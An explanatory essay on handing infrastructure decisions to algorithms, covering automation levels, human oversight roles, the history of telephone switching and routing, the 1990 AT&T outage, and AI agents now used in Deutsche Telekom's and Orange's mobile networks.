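# Handing infrastructure decisions to algorithms: telephone networks, power grids and traffic control, and what happens to public influence

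## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, usually one that a computer carries out, for turning data into a decision or a recommendation. In telephone networks, power grids, road traffic and air traffic, algorithms now make or shape choices that switchboard operators, control-room engineers, police officers and air traffic controllers once made, and in some of these fields the change began about a century ago. Many of these algorithms are ordinary control and optimisation software that most people would not call artificial intelligence. A handover is the move of a decision from a person to an algorithm. Sometimes an organisation orders a handover. At other times it happens over some years without an order, because people stop departing from the algorithm's advice.

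A woman at home phones her brother, who is sitting in his car at a red light. Software selects the radio mast that serves her phone and the path the call takes through the network. When she switches on a lamp, automatic controls keep the grid's supply and demand in balance from one instant to the next. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives this balancing as an example of work for which people are physically too slow. An automatic controller in a roadside cabinet times her brother's red light. No person makes these decisions in the moment, but people decided a good deal beforehand. Engineers wrote the routing software, and somebody at the city chose how many seconds a pedestrian gets to cross.

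### The control loop

Most of these systems run a control loop. They measure something, compare the measurement with a goal, act to reduce the difference, and then measure again. People run such loops too. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a technician who regulates the temperature of an industrial oven by sensing, deciding and acting, and then describes a machine going through the same cycle.

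A household thermostat is about the simplest example of a machine applying a decision rule. It turns the heating on when the room falls more than a small margin, say half a degree, below the target temperature, and off when the room rises more than that margin above it. Without the margin, the boiler would switch on and off all day. Nothing in this rule tests whether the target is sensible. The target comes from outside the thermostat, and it matters a great deal who sets it.

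### Fixed rules, optimisers, trained models and AI agents

The thermostat just described follows a fixed rule. A person wrote the whole rule, and anyone who reads it can work out what the device will do at any temperature.

With an optimiser, people write down something else: an objective, which is a quantity to make as small or as large as possible, and constraints, the limits that any plan must respect. The computer then searches for the best plan within those limits. Suppose the price of electricity changes every hour. A heating optimiser could choose the energy u to use in each of the next 24 hours so as to minimise the total bill,

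p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p₂₄u₂₄,

where p is the price in each hour, subject to the room staying between 18 and 22 degrees throughout. If the optimiser heats the house at four in the morning, nobody wrote "heat at four in the morning". The instruction follows from the prices and the limits, and lowering the bottom limit by one degree may rearrange the whole night. Anyone who wants a different result from an optimiser does better to change the objective or the constraints than to argue with a particular hour.

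Developers build a trained model by choosing a learning method and a set of examples, and the method adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. A thermostat of this sort might use months of readings to learn when a family tends to come home. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which can arise from the training data and which people may have to deduce from the system's behaviour. If the family worked night shifts during the months of training and has since switched to days, the model will heat the house at the wrong hours, and there may be no single line in the program to correct. To change the outcome, somebody has to retrain the model or add a rule that overrides it.

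An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out actions using software tools. An agent told to keep this month's heating bill under a certain sum could check the weather forecast, rewrite the heating schedule and apply for a cheaper tariff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast this with older predictive systems, whose overseers had a single output to check, such as a risk score. An agent takes many steps that nobody explicitly programmed, and because it is designed to be flexible, its developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Testing before release therefore leaves gaps, and some checking has to happen while the agent is running.

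The legal definition of AI is a poor guide to how much a system decides. The Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written by people. They list search and optimisation methods among AI techniques but exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. Under the guidelines, many years of settled use is also a sign that a system falls outside the definition. One excluded example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. On that reading, an optimiser could set the output of every power station in a country without legally being an AI system.

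### Levels of automation

Handovers are usually partial. The best-known scale for grading them originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised ten-point version in 2000, which is reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). Paraphrased, the ten points are:

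| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
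| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single car can operate at several levels. A navigation screen that offers the driver three routes is at level 3. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, which is level 5. The same car brakes by itself in an emergency, faster than anyone could intervene, so its braking is at level 7 or higher, depending on what it reports to the driver afterwards.

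Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Any of them can be automated. A control room may have fully automatic sensors and forecasts while an engineer still makes every choice, and a single level of automation for the whole room would hide that difference. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

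Baum and Laux's sharper complaint is that the scale presents each level as a little more automation than the one before, when the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6. They call the person at level 5 a gate, because nothing happens without approval, and the person at level 6 a switch, who can redirect a process that runs anyway. If the operator is on the telephone or asleep, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. For infrastructure this seems the most useful distinction on the scale, because a missed decision in a control room can do as much harm as a wrong one, and a designer has to choose which of the two will follow from inattention.

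### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms make the same distinction. A person is in the loop when the system cannot produce its decision without them. A person is on the loop when the system acts by default but somebody can step in. Baum and Laux also count a reviewer who reads last week's logs and adjusts the settings as on the loop, though that reviewer is too late to change any decision in the logs. People are out of the loop when the system runs without routine human involvement. Sharma and Pursiainen match each arrangement to a different kind of infrastructure work. They would have people approve the steps that restore service after a failure, supervise steady operation, and leave split-second balancing of the grid to the machine.

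The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues object to the metaphor. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out to the machinery. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" is offering only information and normally doesn't expect you to act on it. Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems have no return path for instructions, so talk of a loop gives a false sense of safety.

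That objection has less force for power stations and traffic signals, where the return path physically exists. But "in the loop" is still ambiguous there, because an engineer with six screens of live data and no working control is in the loop only in the sense of being kept informed. A requirement for human approval can also weaken in practice. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another from an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. The arrangement is still formally at level 5, but the agent is largely making the decision.

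### Four points of influence

Levels and loops describe the person at the controls. They leave out most of the people whom the system affects, and for those people a different division is more useful. Human beings can influence an automated system at four points:

- making the decision themselves;
- overriding the algorithm, which means replacing or stopping its decision in a particular instance;
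- setting the objective and constraints;
- holding public authority over whoever sets them, for instance through a legislature, a regulator or a court.

Losing one of these does not necessarily mean losing the rest. In Baum and Laux's example of a car, nobody can veto an emergency stop, but a person can still adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage, perhaps within a range set by law. The override is gone, but people can still set constraints, and the public still has authority over those constraints.

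A family that installs a thermostat no longer decides when to turn the boiler on and off. The family can still choose the target temperature, shut the heating off on a warm night, and vote for the people who write energy law.

Customers can lose the power to override an automated system while keeping other forms of influence over it. On 30 August 2022, during hot weather and after an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of 22,000 customers for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One man found his air conditioning fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported 88°F indoors. All 22,000 had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. The company said this was the first time in the programme's six years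 that customers could not override an adjustment. For those hours, they also could not choose their target temperature. They were still citizens of a state that regulates its electricity companies. According to Boston 25 News, Xcel had 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, most of whom were never in the programme. Xcel tells customers on the programme's enrolment page that they can opt out of "any event, any time", and lists no exception for emergencies there.

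Californians used the fourth point of influence to protect the second before anyone had lost it. The state's energy commission proposed building standards that would have required new buildings to have thermostats that utilities could control during power emergencies. A consumer advocate called this a "Big Brother thermostat program", according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Selling the Smart Grid* (2008), and the complaint spread well beyond consumer groups. ACHR News' *CEC drops programmable communicating stats from 2008 standard* reports that the commission first gave customers an override and then removed the thermostats from the 2008 standards altogether.

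A government can also restrict how people use controls that they still operate themselves. In July 1979, during an energy shortage, President Jimmy Carter ordered that most American buildings cool their rooms to no lower than 78°F. WRTV's *1979* (2024) lists private homes and hospitals among the exemptions. Building managers could still set their thermostats lower, but they risked fines of up to $10,000. President Ronald Reagan ended the restrictions in 1981, calling them an "excessive regulatory burden". An elected government had chosen the 1979 limit, and the public could persuade it to change the limit. In Colorado in 2022, a company directly applied almost the same temperature, under a contract that at least one customer had not fully understood.

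### Two questions about control

People who worry about losing control of automated systems may mean operator control or public influence. Operator control means that the people running a system, such as the staff of a grid control room, can see what it is doing and stop or redirect it in time. Public influence is the ability of citizens, acting through governments, regulators, courts or collective action, to deliberately change what a system does, including what it is for. The gradual disempowerment argument, which holds that societies could lose their influence piece by piece as machines take over human roles, is mainly about public influence.

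The answers can differ because operators and the public need different things. An operator needs accurate information, a control that works, enough time, and regular practice, because skill fades in people who seldom have to intervene. The public needs a body with legal power over the system, some understanding of which objective or constraint to change, and enough agreement to act. Operators work in seconds or minutes, while legislation can take years. On that August afternoon in Colorado, the utility had excellent control over 22,000 thermostats, but this did not show whether its customers could change the terms on which it used that control. The public can also have influence where the operator has none. A driver cannot intervene in an automatic emergency stop that takes a fraction of a second, but a legislature can spend two years deciding how sensitive the brakes must be, and can later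 revise that decision.

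## Telephone calls: from switchboard operators to networks that route themselves

Every telephone call needs a connection to the right line, and a call to a distant city also needs a path through the network. In the United States, machines took over local connections exchange by exchange between 1892 and 1978. Telephone companies used fixed patterns to choose long-distance paths in the 1950s, and by the 1990s their switches were comparing alternative paths while the caller waited.

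### The switchboard

At a manual exchange, the building where a district's telephone lines met, a small lamp lit up when a caller lifted the receiver. An operator answered, asked for the number and plugged a cord into the matching socket. In a large city she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the destination. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, cite peak rates of 200 to 300 calls an hour for the operators who answered callers and 800 to 1,000 for those who completed the calls. The answering operator also timed calls and wrote the tickets used for billing.

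Operators had considerable discretion. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 assigned customers by name, looked for people around town when they did not answer, and sent for the police or a doctor in an emergency. Operators could also use this discretion against customers. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first commercial automatic switch in the late 1880s, supposedly because the local operator was steering his customers to her husband, a rival undertaker. Price treats this story as industry lore.

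In its developed form, Strowger's system worked from a dial. Each turn sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the number dialled. The routing rule was built into the equipment, so the same digits always led to the same line. Nobody at the exchange could now divert a call to a competitor, or track down a doctor who was out to dinner.

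The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, on 3 November 1892. Eighteen years later only about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers had automatic service, and they were customers of small independent companies.

### Why AT&T took ninety years

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose regional subsidiaries made up the Bell System, served nearly 80 per cent of American telephones by 1932. It tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found neither real savings nor better service. Its engineers began recommending the equipment for large cities in 1917, and the first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service replaced the last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

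AT&T had a strong reason to automate faster. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As the network grew, operators in a big city had to reach more sockets, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more of their colleagues, and each call cost more to handle. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and about half of its workers were operators.

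Drawing on company archives, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the fact that nearly everything else in the business had grown up around the operator. Her tickets supplied the billing records. Her wages were the main variable cost behind the company's prices, which regulators had to approve. Even telephone numbers were designed to be spoken to her. Callers in a large city gave the name of an exchange and then four digits, and they could not dial the name until engineers printed letters beside the numbers on the dial, which let them dial its first three letters. An exchange that went automatic also needed new handsets and directories, and sometimes a new building.

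A small model in the same paper shows why a company in this position might sensibly do nothing. Suppose the company carries out several activities, and each involves a task of its own as well as call switching. Automating a task saves α/2. There is a further benefit, β, when the two tasks match, meaning that people do both or machines do both. Measured against a starting cost of 1, each activity then costs

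- 1 − β if people do both tasks;
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does the switching and people do the rest;
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, for example, the costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Replacing only the operators raises the company's costs, while replacing the whole arrangement cuts running costs by almost a quarter but requires the company to buy many machines at once. In general, automating the switchboard alone raises costs when β is greater than α/2.

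To find out whether the rest of the business changed, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of "cutovers", when engineers disconnected a switchboard and joined its lines to the machines. Using these reports and an AT&T list of large cities, they dated the first cutover in 688 cities that had one before the April 1940 census. They used individual census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after a cutover, with cities that still had manual service as a control group. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over all at once.

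A cutover to automatic switching reduced the number of telephone operators by nearly half. Afterwards, the companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians. One would expect these shifts if other workers had to take over the operators' other duties. They don't measure how many years of delay each dependency caused, so the argument relies on archival evidence for that.

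After AT&T solved these problems, it still needed almost sixty years to finish converting to automatic switching, mostly because of the size of its local markets. Automatic switching paid off where manual switching had become complicated, which had not happened in small towns. Dial service covered 32 per cent of Bell telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, then spread to smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

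Public authorities had a say in the conversion. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, partly because AT&T needed regulatory approval, and newspapers reported the job losses town by town. Congress eventually held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' union. The conversion continued anyway, and regulation may even have encouraged it, since regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital and the company could use investment in machinery to justify higher rates.

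### What happened to the operators

In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the usual ways of matching people between censuses fail. The researchers instead used family trees that genealogists had compiled on the website FamilySearch.

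Operators whose town switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a relative drop of about a third. Those who had been 26 or older were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Former operators in dial towns who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that after a year 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere.

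The next generation fared better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a cutover, but young women in those towns were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. The losses fell mainly on women who had already made a career as operators, and town-wide averages would not show them.

### What the operators could withhold

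On 15 April 1919, seven months before dial service began in Norfolk, some 8,000 telephone operators across New England went on strike. The federal government had taken control of the telephone companies during the First World War and put them under the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson. According to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*, Burleson would neither discuss a new contract with the operators nor let the companies do so. *The Telephone Strike* (Hunter, 1919), a sympathetic article in a union monthly, reported that telephone service stopped for six days, except for a small emergency arrangement for the police and fire services. Other accounts give five days.

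The company tried to staff the switchboards with replacements from other cities, college students and returned soldiers, but it could not restore normal service. GBH's *The More Things Change* (2016) describes taxi drivers and hotel workers who refused to serve the replacements, and a largely Irish police force that arrested no picketers. Under pressure from the press and Massachusetts politicians, Burleson let the company negotiate, and the two sides reached agreement within two days. According to *Boston History Trail Honors IBEW Sister Julia O'Connor* (2025), in the union's magazine The Electrical Worker, the operators won recognition of their right to bargain collectively and a raise of $3 to $4 a week.

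The network could not complete an ordinary call without these women. They could stop a public service by walking out, which gave elected politicians a reason to pressure the official in charge. Pickets outside an automatic exchange would have had much less effect, because local calls would have continued at least until equipment broke down.

Fear of strikes may have influenced some local managers, but it looks like a minor cause of AT&T's automation. Mass Moments credits the strike with the company's decision to depend less on operators, but AT&T's engineers had recommended automatic switching two years earlier. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were almost 9 percentage points more likely to have a cutover by 1940, against an average of 13 per cent for all cities. However, population had nearly ten times the explanatory power, and a past strike made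 no clear difference. Price puts more weight on the steep rise in wages during and after the war.

The operators' union lost its next big strike in 1923, before dial service came to Massachusetts cities such as Lawrence (1924), Worcester (1930) and Lowell (1939). Automation therefore did not cause the union's defeat, though it later removed a source of bargaining power that the operators had already largely lost.

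### Choosing a path between cities

Two exchanges may have a direct link, a bundle of circuits that can each carry one conversation. If every circuit is busy, the network can send a call through an intermediate exchange, and engineers call this alternate routing.

From the late 1950s the Bell System arranged its long-distance exchanges in a fixed hierarchy. Engineers set the routing pattern in advance, with some backup links, and it stayed the same whatever the time of day or the traffic. *A Comparative Study of Dynamic Routing in Circuit-Switched Networks*, a 1995 survey by Trangmoe, gives two reasons for this design. The mechanical switches of the day were slow at calculation, so engineers had them only forward calls. The companies were also reluctant to give the network itself so much control because bad routing decisions could cost them a lot of money, a worry they had decades before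 anyone offered them AI agents for mobile networks.

Their caution was expensive, because a company with a fixed routing pattern had to build enough circuits for the busiest hour of the busiest day, and many of them stood idle the rest of the time. When New York offices open at nine, it is six in the morning in California, so a call between two eastern cities could easily go by way of the west, but the hierarchy did not take advantage of such differences.

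AT&T finished installing dynamic nonhierarchical routing in 1987. Planners divided the day into about ten periods, according to RPI's *Dynamic nonhierarchical routing (DNHR)*, though Trangmoe says the routing tables changed every hour. In each period, a long-distance switch tried the direct link first and then worked down a list of up to 14 paths, each through one intermediate exchange. If a call reached the intermediate exchange but the onward link was full, the network returned it to the first switch to try the next path. The network rejected the call only when no paths were left.

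An optimiser drew up these lists from traffic forecasts. The standard exact method would have needed hundreds of hours of computing even for a moderately large network, so Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, developed an approximate one that could handle the full network in about an hour. The switches only followed the lists. Engineers no longer worked out individual routes, but they still set the objective and decided how many circuits to build.

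Bell Laboratories estimated the likely gains before the system was installed. *Servicing and Real-Time Control of Networks With Dynamic Routing* (Ash, Kafker and Krishnan, 1981) estimated that flexible routing could save reserve capacity worth about 5 per cent of the network's first cost. *Design and Optimization of Networks With Dynamic Routing* (Ash, Cardwell and Murray, 1981) found that a simple scheme limited to two-link paths brought benefits comparable to those of much more complicated schemes. Both results came from the designers' own models. Looking back in 1995, Trangmoe agreed that dynamic routing lowered costs and let more calls through. But the routing tables depended on forecasts, and could send traffic the wrong way on days when people did not call as predicted.

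In 1991 AT&T began to replace the timetable with real-time network routing. When a direct link was full, the switch at the caller's end obtained the current state of every link into the destination and compared it with the state of its own outgoing links. It rated each possible intermediate exchange by the number of spare circuits on whichever of the two links had fewer, then chose the exchange with the highest number. If the links through Denver had 12 and 3 spare circuits and those through Chicago had 7 and 6, the call would go through Chicago, because 6 is more than 3.

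This is also a tiny optimiser, and it ran again for each call that could not go direct. No person could have approved those choices one at a time, but staff could still intervene more broadly. *Traffic Engineering & QoS Methods for IP-, ATM-, & TDM-Based Multiservice Networks* (Ash, 2001) lists reroute controls and special controls for peak days among the functions of the centres that manage such networks.

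### How rerouting can jam a network

A direct call uses one circuit on one link, while a rerouted call uses a circuit on each of two links. This hardly matters when the network is quiet, but when it is nearly full, a single rerouted call can take the last circuit on both links. Two other callers then find their direct links full, and if the network reroutes both, their calls use four circuits.

In a standard model of call routing, every pair of exchanges has a direct link with C circuits. Calls between each pair arrive at a rate that would keep v circuits busy on average if the link had unlimited circuits. If the direct link is full, the network makes one more attempt, through a third exchange picked at random. The call fails if either link on that path is full.

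Let B be the probability that a link is full. Each link then produces an overflow of vB, and each overflowing call needs a circuit on two links, which makes 2vB. A call only adds to the load on one of those links if the other has room too, and the probability of that is 1 − B. The total load on a link is therefore v + 2vB(1 − B), and the blocking must satisfy

B = E(v + 2vB(1 − B), C).

Here E is Erlang's formula, which gives the share of calls that a group of C circuits turns away when the load is a:

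E(a, C) = (a^C / C!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^C / C!).

B appears on both sides of the equation because blocked calls are rerouted, and rerouted calls cause more blocking. As an approximation, the model assumes that links fill up independently.

When C is very large, Erlang's formula simplifies. A link blocks no calls while the load a is below C, and above that it blocks the excess, which is a share 1 − C/a of the load. Let v = 0.95C, so that direct calls alone would keep 95 per cent of the circuits busy. There are then three solutions for B. At B = 0, there is no blocking or rerouting. The second solution is about 0.21. The third, about 0.07, is unstable, so the network cannot stay there.

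The network recovers from a burst of calls if the burst raises blocking to less than about 0.07, and becomes congested if blocking goes higher. Suppose a burst raises blocking to 0.05. The load becomes 0.95C × (1 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.04C, which produces blocking of only 0.04. Blocking falls to 0.02 in the next round and then disappears. If the burst instead raises blocking to 0.10, the load is about 1.12C, and blocking rises to 0.108, then 0.117, and eventually settles at 0.21.

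Demand is the same in both stable states. In the congested one, rerouted calls occupy about a quarter of all circuits and about 8 per cent of callers fail to get through. Without any rerouting, practically every call would have succeeded. The congestion can also outlast the burst that started it. In this model, the congested state disappears only when demand drops below about 0.94C.

Gibbens, Hunt and Kelly studied the effect with equations and simulations in 1990, and credit Nakagome and Mori with first noticing the possibility in 1973. Pollett's *Modelling Bistability in Telecommunications Networks* describes such a network as fluctuating between a state that accepts calls readily and one in which a call may have quite a low chance of acceptance. *Metastability in Loss Networks with Dynamic Alternative Routing* (2020) proved that an approximate version of the random-retry network has three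 phases, depending on the amount of traffic. The large-C equation also has three ranges, with only the good state when traffic is below about 0.94C, only the congested state when it is above C, and either state possible in between.

The solution is trunk reservation, which keeps a few circuits on each link for direct calls so that rerouted calls can use spare capacity without crowding out direct calls. A link accepts a direct call if any circuit is free, but accepts a rerouted call only if at least r circuits are free. When fewer than r are free, direct calls at 0.95C are too few to keep the link full, so calls end faster than new ones begin and circuits become free again.

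Krupp showed in 1982 that reserving circuits improves a network's performance, and Trangmoe reports simulations in which reserving a small number prevents the jam. Under this rule, the network sometimes blocks a call even though circuits are free all the way to its destination. Staff who saw such a call fail might well want to override the rule, but doing so often enough would bring back the instability.

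British Telecom (BT) built trunk reservation into a scheme called Dynamic Alternative Routing. Gibbens, Kelly and Key (1988), in *Dynamic Alternative Routing*, stress that the scheme needs little information. For each pair of exchanges, the system stores the name of one intermediate exchange and sends overflow calls through it as long as they succeed. When an overflow call fails, the caller has to try again, and the system picks a new intermediate exchange at random.

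This method spreads traffic sensibly without a forecast or a central computer. An intermediate exchange that turns away one overflow call in 50 will keep its place for about 50 calls on average, while one that turns away one in 10 will keep it for about 10, so more traffic goes where there is room. The method is a fixed rule that includes a random draw, and it is easy to learn. But to predict the path of a particular call, one would have to know which calls had recently failed and how the random draws had come out.

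### The failure of 15 January 1990

Trunk reservation protects a network from too many calls, but it did not help against a programming error that AT&T had installed in its long-distance switches across the country.

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, a switch in New York detected a minor problem and took itself out of service for a few seconds to reset, as its designers had intended. It first sent connected switches a message to hold their calls. After the reset it began sending out calls again, and each neighbouring switch started to update its records to show that New York was back. If a second call message arrived during the update, within about a hundredth of a second of the first, one misplaced instruction in a recent software upgrade caused the neighbouring switch to overwrite data it needed.

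That switch detected the damage, then stopped, reset and came back into service, as the New York switch had. Its first calls after the reset set off the same error in the switches around it. The resets spread through AT&T's 114 long-distance switches, and switches that had already recovered kept resetting again. Each switch was following a sound procedure for handling its own faults, but together the switches kept one another out of service.

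The disruption lasted about nine hours. Around half of the long-distance calls attempted through AT&T failed, tens of millions in all. The faulty program was in the switches themselves, and they failed together because they all ran it. Trangmoe instead blames a central "routing computer" and counts the episode as an argument for spreading routing decisions among the switches. Spreading the decisions more widely would not have helped unless some switches had been running different software.

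AT&T's engineers saw the trouble almost at once on the displays in their operations centre in New Jersey, but their standard procedures did not stop it. They eventually cut the number of messages passing between the switches. This made a second message less likely to arrive during an update, and the switches kept running. The engineers then went back to the previous version of the software while they corrected the new one.

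## Telephone networks today: AI agents and emergency calls

Unlike AT&T's long-distance switches, a mobile network has to keep a call going while the caller drives away from the mast that carries it. The phone keeps measuring the signals from nearby masts. When another mast's signal has been stronger than the current one's by a set margin, say 3 decibels, for a set time, say a third of a second, the phone reports this and the network moves the call. Without the margin, a phone halfway between two masts would keep switching between them, just as a thermostat without one would keep turning the heating on and off.

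The network also controls how strongly each phone transmits. A phone should transmit just strongly enough for the mast to pick up its signal, because that signal interferes with everyone else's. In third-generation (3G) networks, the mast adjusted each phone's power up or down 1,500 times a second. Antenna tilt changes more slowly. Tilting an antenna down shrinks the area it serves and reduces interference with its neighbours, and tilting it up does the reverse. If a mast fails, the masts around it can tilt up or raise their power to cover part of the gap until a repair crew arrives.

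Engineers used to choose most of these settings mast by mast, often after driving around with measuring equipment. The first 4G standards, from 2008, included some "self-organising functions" that adjust settings automatically, and later versions added more. One function counts calls that drop because the network moved them too late, and calls that bounce back to the old mast straight after a move. If late moves are the bigger problem, it lowers the margin between those two masts, and if bounces are, it raises the margin. The function is itself a fixed rule, which adjusts a setting in another fixed rule. Engineers still set the targets and the margin's allowed range, but they had given up most individual decisions well before anyone connected a language model to a network.

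### The TM Forum's levels

The TM Forum, an association of telephone companies and their suppliers, introduced a scale of network autonomy in TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019). It separates roughly the same functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did, and adds the setting of goals. In outline:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Displays information | Everything else |
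| 1, assisted | Carries out some repetitive tasks | Monitor, analyse, decide and do the rest |
| 2, partial | Carries out changes and shares the monitoring | Analyse and decide |
| 3, conditional | Monitors, carries out changes, shares analysis and decisions | Share analysis and decisions, set goals |
| 4, high | Monitors, analyses, decides and acts | Set goals, with help from the system |
| 5, full | All of this, for every service and every part of the network | No routine role |

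The large change for people comes at level 4, where an engineer states an outcome, such as smooth video calls around a stadium on Saturday, and sets limits on cost or energy. The system then chooses the actions alone. People have given up the first of the four points of influence and depend mainly on the third.

Claims to have reached level 4 usually concern a single function. Telefónica, the Spanish operator, counted 12 level 4 "use cases" at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and aims for an average level of 3.75 across its operations by 2028 and 4 by 2030. China Mobile has automated fault management in regions with 660 million subscribers. Yet the TM Forum put the industry between levels 1.5 and 2.1 in May 2026, according to OVR News' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026). Part of the reason is a lack of end-to-end automation, which TM Forum's *Autonomous networks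 level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) attributes to incompatible equipment, fragmented designs and heavy customisation.

Levels describe who does the work, and a high level doesn't show that the service is better. Operators can rate themselves with a TM Forum benchmarking tool. A newer service checks these ratings, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, but it still validates the level rather than the quality of the operator's service.

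TelcoTitans reports that incidents at the Finnish operator Elisa fell by 83 per cent over fifteen years, while data traffic grew more than twentyfold and spending stayed flat. The incident count is Elisa's own, and language-model agents did not exist for most of those years, so most of the improvement probably came from ordinary automation. An executive at the Norwegian operator Telenor described his group as "still in the beginning".

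### Deutsche Telekom's agents

In November 2025 the German operator Deutsche Telekom began using RAN Guardian, a system of several AI agents built on Google's Gemini models. RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and the equipment that controls them. In an article for the company, Geelen describes how the system works in three steps. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size and location. Another compares the expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas, watches the load in real time and recommends changes. A third makes the changes, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting a configuration, and records the results.

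A self-organising function could already respond to a crowd once it had arrived. The language model mainly adds advance notice, for example by finding on a town's website that a Christmas market opens on Friday. Deutsche Telekom describes the corrective actions as autonomous, which would put them at level 7 or higher on the Sheridan scale.

*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) presents the company's results. RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the 2026 Carnival season, it identified about 130 events expected to draw more than 10,000 people each and checked all 611 mobile sites that served them. Only five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them. The company also reports that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours, though its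 earlier article reported a drop from roughly an hour to a few minutes.

These numbers measure activity and speed. Comparing dropped calls or data speeds at similar events with and without the agents would help show whether callers were better off. Existing capacity also seems to have been nearly always enough during Carnival, since more than 99 per cent of the sites never reached peak load.

A second system, MINDR, extends the approach from the masts to the links between them and to the core, the central equipment that sets up calls and connections. Deutsche Telekom announced it in early 2026 and planned the first production releases for later that year. Its agents collect data from all parts of the network, propose causes for a fault and check one another's proposals. They then "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate", according to Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *MINDR*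 (2026).

*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was moving from separate uses of AI towards automation of the whole network, while keeping human approval for critical changes. How much this protects the network depends on which changes count as critical. Adjusting a few masts around a Carnival parade evidently does not count, while a change to the core, where one mistake can cut off a region, is an obvious candidate. But a person or a program has to classify each change first, and a dangerous change wrongly classified as non-critical would go ahead without approval.

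### Orange's sequence and the problem of proof

The French operator Orange describes a more gradual path. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), its software engineering chief Philippe Ensarguet sets out four stages in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and finally coordinates work across parts of the network. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person changes from a gate to a switch between the second and third stages. RAN Guardian is already at the third stage and MINDR is an attempt at the fourth, so the two companies seem to differ more about pace than direction.

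Orange uses agents in areas that include 5G security, energy saving in the radio network and incident management. Ensarguet told Tomás (2026), in *Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange*, that operators would not succeed by jumping straight to full autonomy. He also proposed that, to judge results, a company should show which AI it used, which decision changed, which operational measure improved as a result, and what that was worth, with evidence for each link. Deutsche Telekom's published figures cover the first two links and, in the time saved, some of the third. Ensarguet considers agentic AI too immature for mission-critical network work, according to TelecomTV's *Agentic AI “not even a teenager”*.

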